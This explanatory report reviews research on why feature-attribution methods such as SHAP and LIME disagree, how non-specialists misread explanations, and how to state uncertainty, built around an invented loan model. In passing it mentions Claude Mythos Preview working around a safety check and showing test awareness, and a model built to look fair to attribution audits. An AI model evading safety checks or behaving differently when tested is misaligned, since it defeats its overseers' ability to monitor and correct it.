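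A non-specialist could easily misread these scores. Feature agreement of 2/3 is the lowest possible result here, because any two sets of three features chosen from four must share at least two, but it sounds fairly good. Sign agreement is 2/3 because the two shared features have matching signs, but a reader could think it means that one feature has conflicting signs. The methods do conflict over short account history, but the score leaves that out because the second method ranks the feature fourth. With k = 4, feature agreement would be perfect and sign agreement would be 3/4. The measures are useful for comparing methods over thousands of cases, but a report about one applicant should name the disputed features.

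### How large is the disagreement in practice?

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. They used enough samples that adding more barely changed the explanations, so little of what they found is due to sampling error.

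For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. Disagreement was also similar or stronger for neural networks compared with logistic regression, a much simpler model.

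On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed-rank agreement of 0.82. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no rank correlation (0.001) when scoring individual pixels.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, summarise the study as showing a median rank correlation below 0.5, but no single figure can represent results this varied. The scores also depend on the number of features. On COMPAS, two methods that each pick five of seven features must have a feature agreement of at least 0.6. Two random rankings of a 44-word text, about the average length in the news data, would match at about 2% of positions, so a rank agreement of 0.1 for such a text is low but better than chance.

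### How do analysts choose between explanations?

In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people (24 in their introduction) pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. About half were academics and the rest worked in industry. In 68% of answers, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed, even though, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers had picked the defendant for whom each pair of methods agreed best.

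The researchers then asked which explanation participants would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradients multiplied by the input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. In 23% of the reasons, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Matching intuition is a poor reason to rely on an explanation, because one that reveals a fault in the model will often look wrong.

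In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants said they had encountered disagreement between methods in their own work. Seven resolved it with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or one with good documentation, and five had no way to resolve it. Only two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no solution, but this is 12 of these 14 people, not a share of everyone surveyed. The group is small, but its answers give little reason to think that a published explanation usually results from a principled choice.

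### Why the methods disagree

Every attribution method depends on choices that its output doesn't show. Sarpong and Commey identify five: the baseline, what it means for a feature to be missing, the path from the baseline to the input, how the software alters the input, and the rule for passing a score back through a neural network. No method uses all five, but two methods that differ on any of them may measure different things.

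What "missing" means can matter a great deal when features are related. Suppose a smaller, invented loan model ignores debt and predicts a risk of 0.40 for applicants with missed payments and 0.10 for everyone else. Half of applicants have missed payments, and these are exactly the applicants with high debt. Each of them gets a prediction 0.15 above the average of 0.25.

If the software fills in missing values from any applicant, missed payments get the whole +0.15 and debt gets zero. If it uses only applicants who match on the known features, high debt implies missed payments, so each feature gets +0.075. Both results are correct SHAP values. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses debt needs the version that gives zero, while someone who wants to know which facts about a person go with a high score may prefer the other. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions generally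 match only when features are independent, so a reported SHAP value for debt is incomplete unless the report says which version it used.

These choices also explain a pattern in the results of Krishna and colleagues. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad because both measure sensitivity to small changes. Gradients multiplied by the input agreed with integrated gradients because the first method is a crude, one-step version of the second with a baseline of zero. Plain gradients, however, disagreed strongly with integrated gradients.

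Sarpong and Commey recommend that, before reporting a disagreement, analysts confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, compare the baselines and the treatment of missing features, and measure each method's approximation error. If all of this matches and the results still differ, the disagreement is worth reporting.

They also propose a stricter principle, that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a definition of missing features and a way of altering the input. Otherwise, it "reflects the choices, not the model". The loan example shows that this principle is too strict. SHAP and the second method vary different combinations of features, but they would give identical scores for an additive model, which has no interactions between features. Their disagreement therefore proves that the bank's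 model is not additive.

Methods may also disagree because of limits on what any attribution method can do. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can be linear, complete and, by a certain criterion, faithful all at once. A linear method explains the sum of two models by adding up their separate explanations. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. SHAP and integrated gradients are both linear and complete, so they would fail the faithfulness criterion.

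The proof, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, shows a limit on what any one method can achieve. It doesn't support their conclusion that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable, because two methods subject to that limit can still rank an applicant's features the same way. LIME and KernelSHAP also agreed closely on image regions. The proof is a reason to doubt claims that a method is best for every purpose, but it isn't evidence that a particular explanation is wrong.

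### Choosing one method in advance

A bank could choose its method before seeing any results and explain its choice. This prevents analysts from picking whichever explanation looks most sensible or flattering. The choice should depend on what the reader needs to know. For example, if an applicant asks how much the debt ratio alone affected the prediction, the invented second method gives a more direct answer than SHAP.

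Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for documenting such a choice. It is their own proposal, not an established standard.

| Part of the checklist | What the analyst reports |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output explained; what counts as a feature and how the chart displays the scores; the baseline |
| The method | How it treats missing features; the path or sampling design; its mathematical guarantees; approximation error and random seeds |
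| The evidence | A sanity check; a measure of faithfulness or stability; known weaknesses in this setting |

The credit-risk example fits in one paragraph. It specifies 14 features, a comparison group of 1,000 applicants and an exact calculation with no sampling error. It also includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the method understates their joint effect. Most of this belongs in an appendix, but a loan officer should see the comparison group and the warning.

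When a report includes only one method, readers can't see what results other methods would have produced. The checklist doesn't fix this, because it has no item for listing the other methods the analyst tried. A bank that has already run a second method should say so.

### Showing every result

Publishing all the explanations avoids this problem but leaves readers to make sense of them. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool to help with this, which displays TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees), KernelSHAP and LIME side by side for a random forest. Colours show how each range of a feature's values affects the prediction, and squares show how many of the forest's if-then rules for the selected outcome use that range.

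The researchers tried it on German credit data, with a forest that classified about 76% of test applicants correctly. All three attribution methods associated savings below 100 DM with bad credit risk, and the rules supported this. The methods agreed less about age. TreeSHAP and LIME gave positive scores to the youngest applicants and negative scores to several older groups, while KernelSHAP's scores were close to neutral for everyone but the youngest. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate SHAP values, so this difference probably comes from their settings or from approximation. An analyst should investigate this kind of disagreement before showing it to anyone else.

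Three specialists tested XALIGN on weather data. All agreed it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but two were unsure whether they understood why the model had made its predictions. The weather expert, who had less background in explanation methods, found it harder to connect the rules with the scores. Users have to judge agreement by eye, and the study didn't compare XALIGN with another tool. XALIGN seems better suited to the analysts who prepare a report than to the people who read it.

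Reporting everything can also give irrelevant results the same prominence as relevant ones. Without guidance, a reader may choose the explanation they like, as many of the survey participants did.

### Does seeing the other side reduce overreliance?

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested whether an opposing explanation reduces overreliance, which means following a model when its output is wrong. The opposing explanation came from a second model that made the opposite prediction, not from a second method applied to the same model.

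The 178 participants, whom the researchers recruited online, judged whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw the main model's predictions, eight of which were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups of about 45:

- One group saw only the predictions.
- One also saw highlighted words supporting each prediction.
- One saw those words plus the second model's opposite prediction, with the words supporting it.
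- One saw words for and against each prediction, all from the main model.

People who saw the dissenting model followed wrong predictions significantly less often than those who saw only supporting words (p < 0.001, meaning a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance). They also followed them less often than people who saw both kinds of evidence from one model (p = 0.009), so the extra information alone doesn't explain the effect. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

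This is encouraging, but the participants may not have become better at telling good advice from bad. Each review had only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong prediction always led to the correct answer. If overall accuracy stayed the same, participants must have lost as many correct answers by rejecting good advice as they gained by rejecting bad advice.

Because of the reviews chosen, ignoring the model also did little harm to accuracy. The model was right about 87% of the time in general but only 60% of the time on these 20 reviews, close to the 61% scored by a separate group working without any model. With a more accurate model, the same distrust could make decisions worse. Also, no group saw the second model's prediction without its explanation, so the prediction alone might have worked just as well.

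For the invented bank, the experiment suggests that stating a disagreement openly can make readers less deferential. Reingold and colleagues make no claims beyond this one task, and the experiment doesn't show that conflicting SHAP and LIME charts would have the same effect.

### Averaging the results

To average the results into a single ranking, the bank would have to use each factor's position under the two methods, because the raw scores are on different scales. Missed payments would come first with an average position of 1.5, followed by debt ratio at 2, income at 3 and short account history at 3.5. Neither method produced this order, and it would not show readers that the methods disagree about the sign for account history.

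*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier work that combined explanations to make them more stable. Combining explanations can be useful when they are noisy estimates of the same quantity. When they measure different quantities, as in the loan example, it's hard to say what their average means.

### Reporting only what the methods share

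The bank could instead report only the findings that both methods support, much as a partial order keeps only the statements that hold in every good model. For this applicant, it would say that missed payments and the debt ratio raise the predicted risk and that income lowers it. This is the safest short summary, but it hides the dispute over account history, and a reader may assume that account history played no part.

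Agreement can also come from a shared flaw. LIME and KernelSHAP both test a model on unrealistic combinations of values. Sarpong and Commey describe a model that discriminates against real applicants but shows no bias on those combinations, so either method can make it look fair. An auditor who ran both and saw them agree would be falsely reassured. In the loan example, SHAP and the second method both mix values from different applicants, so they share this weakness.

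In the German credit data, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues found that all three attribution methods agreed on one feature, other instalment plans, but the forest's rules pointed the other way. The attribution methods may share an error, but the rules aren't a perfect check because each rule counts the same whether it applies to hundreds of applicants or to two. The researchers sensibly treat the conflict as a reason for caution, and warn that agreement between methods doesn't show that a model is correct, fair or causally valid.

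For language models also, an interpretation that reconciles the results of two methods, such as Anthropic's account of how Claude Mythos Preview worked around a safety check, still needs its own test.

### Training the disagreement away

Schwarzschild and colleagues addressed disagreement by changing how the model is trained rather than how results are reported. They rewarded a neural network for accuracy and for agreement between its plain gradients and its integrated gradients. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how much weight agreement gets.

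With the setting at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between those two methods rose from 87% to 96% on Californian housing data that the network hadn't seen. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points as agreement improved. The networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

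The researchers also checked whether the methods now agreed on irrelevant features. They added random columns to the data and counted how often these appeared among the five most important features. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell slightly, from 11.8% to 9.1%, so by this test the explanations hadn't become less informative.

This approach can't settle a dispute about a model that a bank already uses, because it produces a different model. Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when the developer has trained the network to produce it. A model card should disclose this training, or readers will take the agreement for independent confirmation. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable, and they didn't test whether people make better judgements with these networks.

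### A paragraph for the loan report

For most reports, the best approach is to choose a main method in advance, state what other methods confirm, and name any dispute that could affect what the reader does. The invented bank's analysts could write this for its loan officers:

> In this invented example, a model predicts a 47% default risk for a loan applicant, compared with an average of 20% for all applicants. Two methods of explaining the prediction agree that missed payments and the debt ratio raised it and that income lowered it. They disagree about which of the first two mattered more, and about whether the short account history raised or lowered the prediction. The effect of at least one feature depends on the others, so the methods can give different answers. An analyst should look into the disagreement before anyone tells the applicant that debt was the main reason for the score or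 that the short account history counted against them. Anyone who plans to advise the applicant to pay off debt should first get a new prediction with the lower debt ratio.

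## What do non-specialist readers take from explanations?

The invented bank's paragraph tells loan officers not to give debt as the main reason for the score until an analyst has looked into it. Some officers may give that reason anyway, and asking them whether the paragraph was clear won't reveal this. Researchers measure whether readers can say what an explanation means, whether they make better decisions with it, and how well they think they understand it or how much they trust it. High ratings of trust or self-assessed understanding don't guarantee accurate understanding or better decisions. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of 316 people using credit applications, reports the accuracy of participants' understanding separately from how easy they found the explanations.

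### Can readers tell what the model does?

An explanation is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the model is for. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) asked 20 analysts to explore a standard model card and think aloud. All used machine-learning or language models at work but had no degree-level training in the subject, and half used programming tools at least weekly. The card described a sentiment analysis model, which labels text as positive or negative.

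Almost half of the analysts couldn't correctly describe what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some general way but couldn't predict its outputs, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly weren't confident. Some of the confusion arose because the information was split between two cards, one for the original language model and one for the version adapted for sentiment analysis.

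The analysts then tried an interactive card that opened with a short summary, hid the technical detail until they asked for it, and let them type in their own sentences. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand. Crisan and colleagues also report that the card helped people describe the model accurately. But everyone saw it second, after a demonstration, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Many of the helpful features, such as warnings and visual cues, would also work on a printed card.

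The researchers had earlier interviewed ten specialists in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. All ten doubted that non-experts would understand the standard card, yet the analysts were more confused than the researchers had expected. Specialists may also fail to predict which words readers will misunderstand. One analyst took "bias" to be a technical term for a model that fits its training data too closely, and said it had nothing to do with discrimination.

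Rewriting documentation in plain language can introduce errors. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Brooks, Huang and Mace propose short cards for policymakers and rewrite a passage about Meta's Llama 3.1 as an example. The original says that Meta tuned the model to match human preferences for helpfulness and safety. Their version mentions human feedback but omits that aim, and it adds that nobody manually monitored the training of the base version, which the original doesn't say. It also says the model forms "a general model of logic and grammatical rules", a claim about the model's internal workings that would need interpretability evidence.

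Brooks and colleagues say that their version is easier for non-technical readers to understand, but they report no test with policymakers. Their argument about omissions is stronger. They describe a card for a model trained on a public image dataset in which researchers had found child sexual abuse material. The card included a warning about "disturbing content" but didn't mention that finding. Testing whether readers understood the card wouldn't have exposed the omission, because the test would have covered only what was in the card.

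### Finding the biggest number is easier than knowing what it means

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested feature attributions on 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each participant read four fictional patient cases, each with a cancer risk from the QCancer algorithm and an explanation of that risk. Two explanations were SHAP charts. The other two used Occlusion-1, a simpler method that resets one feature to a healthy patient's value and measures how much the prediction changes. Half the participants saw Occlusion-1 as a chart and half saw it as text.

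Most people could find the feature with the largest score. In at least three of the four cases, 72% of the public and 86% of the students named it correctly. The researchers then asked what a feature's percentage meant and offered four descriptions, so guessing would give 25%. The paper reports the results as odds, which convert to these approximate percentages for a typical participant:

| Group | Chose the right meaning for SHAP | Chose the right meaning for Occlusion-1 |
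|---|---|---|
| Public | 32% | 24% |
| Medical students | 24% | 39% |

Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was clearly better than guessing, even though every explanation came with a note on how to interpret the percentages. Yet the public rated their own understanding of the Occlusion-1 text at 6.55 out of 10, compared with 5.62 for the SHAP charts. The students also rated the text higher. Someone who relied on these ratings would choose the text and assume that readers understood it.

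Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have been too hard. The correct description of SHAP was also vague, calling the percentage "a representative importance" based on different configurations of the other features. But the text explanations were also ambiguous. For one patient with a predicted risk of 31.9%, the text said that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%". By the method's definition, this means 30.8 percentage points, so the predicted risk without that symptom would be about 1%. A reader could just as easily take it as a relative increase, from about 24% to 32%. Giving the predicted risk with and without the symptom would remove the ambiguity.

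The specialists who tried XALIGN suggested to Kathirgamanathan and colleagues that a written summary would help users with no background in explanation methods. These users would probably like one, but the QCancer results are a reason to check whether they understand it.

### Does the format matter?

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) reports that presenting explanations as text, rules or a bar chart made no detectable difference. In the experiment, 213 people adjusted the settings of a simulated egg cooker, starting from an AI system's imperfect recommendations. They cooked three eggs without an explanation, with up to five attempts at each, and then three more with an explanation. Each of three groups saw a different format.

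The success rate rose from 29% to 54%, and participants needed fewer attempts. Their ratings of understanding and trust, collected in separate questionnaires, also rose. None of these results differed significantly between the formats. However, the explanations always came in the second half, so some of the gain may come from practice.

The egg-cooker explanations also told people which settings to change, so they were closer to instructions than to a SHAP chart. People can follow an instruction in almost any format. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that designers of such tuning tools needn't worry about the format, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the formats work equally well. It is even weaker evidence about charts that readers have to interpret before acting.

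*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of explanation in a study of 236 people estimating Dutch house prices. One group saw only the AI's predictions, and another also saw SHAP scores. A third saw a point counterfactual, which is a single set of changes to the house that would lower the predicted price by 50,000. The last group saw an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature instead of an exact one.

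When shown the AI's prediction, people who also saw ranges estimated the true prices more accurately than people who saw no explanation. People who saw either of the other two types of explanation didn't do significantly better than those who saw none. The paper's abstract describes ranges as clearly superior to the other explanations, but the comparisons in the paper found no significant difference between the three types. One explanation can be significantly better than no explanation while another narrowly misses significance, even if the two are about equally good.

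Participants then tried to predict the AI's estimates for new houses. No group did significantly better than another, so the explanations seem to have taught people little about the model that they could apply to other houses. Finally, participants chose between making their own estimate and using the AI's. The group that had seen ranges chose the AI more often than the control group, but only when all ten features of the house were visible. Röber and colleagues treat this choice as a measure of trust. They didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so they can't say whether the extra trust was justified.

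This modestly supports giving refused loan applicants advice that includes a range, but it doesn't show that they would understand the bank's model better.

### When an explanation supports a wrong answer

Trust is harmful when the output is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied this misplaced trust using exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems were too hard for most of them. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions and paid them extra for correct judgements.

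| What people saw with the question | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers. Arguments for and against together were the most useful, because people who saw them accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. This fits the earlier result that a dissenting explanation can reduce overreliance. But each figure for wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgements, so small gaps could easily be due to chance. Even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments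 is uncertain.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw written reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, and people who saw a summary of the reasoning accepted them slightly less often. This comparison doesn't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and summaries can make wrong answers harder to detect. The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest, at 47.3%, in the group with no explanation, because people who saw explanations accepted more of the correct answers. The choice of measure therefore affects whether an explanation looks harmful.

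The participants' ratings are another reason not to rely on satisfaction. In 83.0% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for DeepSeek R1's own written reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards, so it couldn't have been a record of how DeepSeek R1 reached the answer.

Explanations can also fail to protect people with relevant training. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial in which clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The researchers assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.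 Each clinician assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were 4.4% more accurate with a standard AI model and image explanations than without AI. They also found that accuracy fell by 11.3% when the model was systematically biased, and that explanations didn't prevent the harm. The 4.4% gain combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so it isn't evidence that the explanation itself helped.

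The explanations contained a clue to the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Similarly, a bank's loan officers could see an odd feature at the top of a chart and not take it as a sign that the prediction was wrong. If the analysts know that a feature is irrelevant, they should say so directly in the report.

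### Do experts do better?

Experience with machine learning doesn't prevent misreadings. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools, one of them the standard SHAP software. According to Hong and colleagues' summary, data scientists often misused the tools and trusted the output too much. Researchers can make similar mistakes in print. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviews business papers that treat SHAP or LIME scores as evidence about the real world.

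Even for medical experts, adding an explanation to an AI's prediction may do little to improve accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with AI support. Adding explanations raised their trust and confidence but didn't significantly improve their accuracy further. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI, and 88.5% with the AI and a saliency map, but the last increase wasn't statistically significant.

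The evidence on clinicians is also fairly weak. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found no significant difference in accuracy between radiographers and students, although the radiographers did better in every condition. The radiographers viewed the images on their own devices, in worse conditions than at work, so the result is poor evidence that clinical experience makes no difference.

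### Why the findings conflict

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. In some studies, explanations made people rely more on an AI whether it was right or wrong, while in others they reduced overreliance and improved decisions. Differences between the tasks probably explain some of this variation. The egg-cooker participants could try a setting, see the result and try again, but a clinician or loan officer usually can't test a decision that way before making it.

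Readers' prior knowledge may also affect how much an explanation helps them. Among the exam participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 56.7% with arguments for and against. Those who said they already knew the answer were right 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 61.5% of the time with both arguments. These groups are small, so the drop may be due to chance, but a format that helps novices may not help people who already know the subject.

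The studies also measure different outcomes. The people who saw ranges for house prices made better estimates but did not get better at predicting the AI, so measuring only one of these would have led to a different conclusion. None of the experiments had stakes like those of a real loan or diagnosis. The exam participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, and the clinicians in the randomised trial assessed written cases. People may read more carefully when a mistake could hurt someone, or less carefully when they have many cases to get through.

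### Testing a report on five to ten readers

A documentation team can't run a trial for every model card, but it can ask a few intended readers what they would conclude from the card and what they would do. None of these studies tested whether this improves the published document, so the evidence for it is indirect. The best argument for it is the model card study, in which ten specialists expected problems and readers still had more trouble than the researchers had foreseen.

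A small test is good at finding common misreadings. If a share p of all readers would misread a sentence, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen readers does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 40% of readers would misread a sentence, roughly the rate for the standard model card, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five readers will misread it. For a mistake that 10% would make, the chance is 41% with five readers and 65% with ten. Even if all ten readers understand the sentence, the true rate of misreading could plausibly be as high as 26%.

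The invented bank could give its paragraph to some loan officers who hadn't worked on the model, and ask these questions:

| Question about the invented applicant | Acceptable answer | Sign of a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model predict? | A 47% risk of default, compared with an average of 20% | "This person will default" |
| Was debt the main reason? | The two methods disagree | "Yes" |
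| What would happen to the predicted risk if the applicant paid off the debt? | Someone has to rerun the model to find out | A specific figure, or a promise that it would fall |
| What would you do next? | Ask an analyst to look into the disagreement | Tell the applicant that a short account history counted against them |

The analysts should write down the acceptable answers before the test, so that they aren't tempted to excuse a wrong one. Open-ended questions should come first, because multiple-choice options can reveal the answer. The analysts can then use a four-option question, like the one in the QCancer study, to check whether readers know what a score measures. Such a test needn't cost much. Rago and colleagues paid members of the public about $4.50 each.

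The bank could check for overreliance by adding a case in which the prediction is wrong for a reason an officer could spot, such as a debt entered twice. Ten readers are too few to measure how often officers would miss the error, but if several approve the result without comment, the report needs a clearer warning. The analysts should test the revised version on new readers, since the first group will already know what to look for.

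## Which words, numbers and graphics convey uncertainty without misleading?

The invented bank has intervals for its results, but the paragraph it tests on its loan officers doesn't include them. When the bank retrained its model 1,000 times, the debt ratio's share of the applicant's risk usually fell between 9 and 21 points. The bank could easily add that range, but readers may misjudge it, and some doubts can't be expressed as an interval. Few researchers have studied how to convey uncertainty about interpretability findings, so most of the evidence comes from official statistics, health and climate science.

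### Doubt about a number and doubt about the evidence

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes direct uncertainty, which concerns the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it. The bank's range of 9 to 21 points expresses direct uncertainty. SHAP also tests the model on combinations of values that real applicants may never have, which creates indirect uncertainty that a wider range wouldn't express.

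The same distinction applies to language models. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic could have reported the share of turns showing test awareness as a range, from 7.6% without the ambiguous turns to 17.0% with them. That range would cover only uncertainty about how to grade the verbalizer's descriptions. Anthropic would need a separate sentence to say that the verbalizer may have made up some of them.

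In two trials cited by Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, people tended to assume that evidence was of high quality unless the text told them otherwise. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* reports an experiment on eye protection against COVID-19 in which people who read that the evidence was of low quality trusted the information less, thought the protection less effective and were less inclined to wear it than people who read that the evidence was of high quality.

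### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Organisations sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 participants in total, that tested whether this fear is justified. Some participants read only a number, such as an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also read a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

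The researchers combined the four experiments and expressed each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Effect compared with the number alone | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

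A range therefore reduced trust only a little, while an unquantified warning reduced it more. This may be partly because the range in the unemployment text extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, which readers of the verbal statement couldn't know. Ranges for attribution scores are often much wider. For example, the bank's range for the debt ratio extends 40% either side.

A later experiment partly addresses this concern. It used a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Trust in the number still didn't drop significantly when the text gave both the estimate and the range. It did drop when the text gave only the range or wrote "±99,000", although the ± format caused no significant drop in a separate experiment about migration. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect because readers didn't notice any uncertainty.

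When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range given around a number, participants' sense of how uncertain the number was didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest that, without more context, people couldn't tell whether a range was wide. Someone who trusts a figure of 116,000 just as much after reading that it could be 17,000 may not have taken in the range. A report should therefore explain what the range rules out and what it leaves open.

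In a field experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% presented in different ways. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the rate seem slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19) but did not significantly reduce trust in the number or the statisticians.

Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in 12 countries. On a seven-point scale, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and a verbal statement lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement significantly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In their second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, the range did not significantly affect trust, but it also did not make the number seem more uncertain.

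These results agree well with the earlier ones, though three of the four original researchers also worked on the replication. Other evidence is more mixed. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as the opposite. Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists.

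For the invented bank, the safest format is the estimate followed by its range. But trust isn't the only goal, because readers should trust a finding less if the evidence for it is weak.

### What readers think "likely" means

People interpret words such as "likely" very differently, even though these words seem more precise than "could be somewhat higher or lower". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives each of its terms a fixed probability range. "Likely" means 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100% and "virtually certain" 99–100%. The terms for low probabilities mirror these, and "about as likely as not" means 33–66%.

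Psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how people interpret the IPCC's terms for probability. According to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)'s *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers' interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions poorly, and giving them the conversion table helped only slightly. The meanings people assigned to different terms overlapped, and some people put the terms in the wrong order. Readers also tended to think that terms for high probabilities meant lower ones than the IPCC intended, and that terms for low probabilities meant higher ones.

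Context also changes what a probability word means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, the public's estimates for "likely" ranged from below 10% to 100%. Ten of 19 professional forecasters put it at 50% or less, and one considered triggering an avalanche "likely" if it would happen on 8 slopes out of 100. This may be because even a 10% chance of an avalanche is high. Similarly, a loan officer could describe the invented applicant as "likely to default" because 47% is more than twice the average, although the IPCC would call 47% "about as likely as not".

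Organisations don't agree on the definitions either. In the comparison of official scales in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% to EFSA and 60–90% to NATO, while the IPCC's range goes up to 100%. "Very unlikely" means 0–10% to the IPCC but 5–20% in the US intelligence guidelines. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested different formats on 924 people. One format puts the numbers in brackets straight after the words, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", so readers don't have to find a table or guess which organisation's definition applies.

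### Could an attribution claim use the IPCC's scales?

The IPCC has a second scale, for confidence in a finding. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence from very low to very high. The level is qualitative, so "high confidence" doesn't stand for a percentage.

To use the likelihood scale for an attribution, the bank would need to make a claim that could be false and state the source of variation. "Debt is very likely important" does neither. The bank could instead write "The debt ratio would very likely have a positive SHAP value if the bank retrained the model", which it can check by retraining the model.

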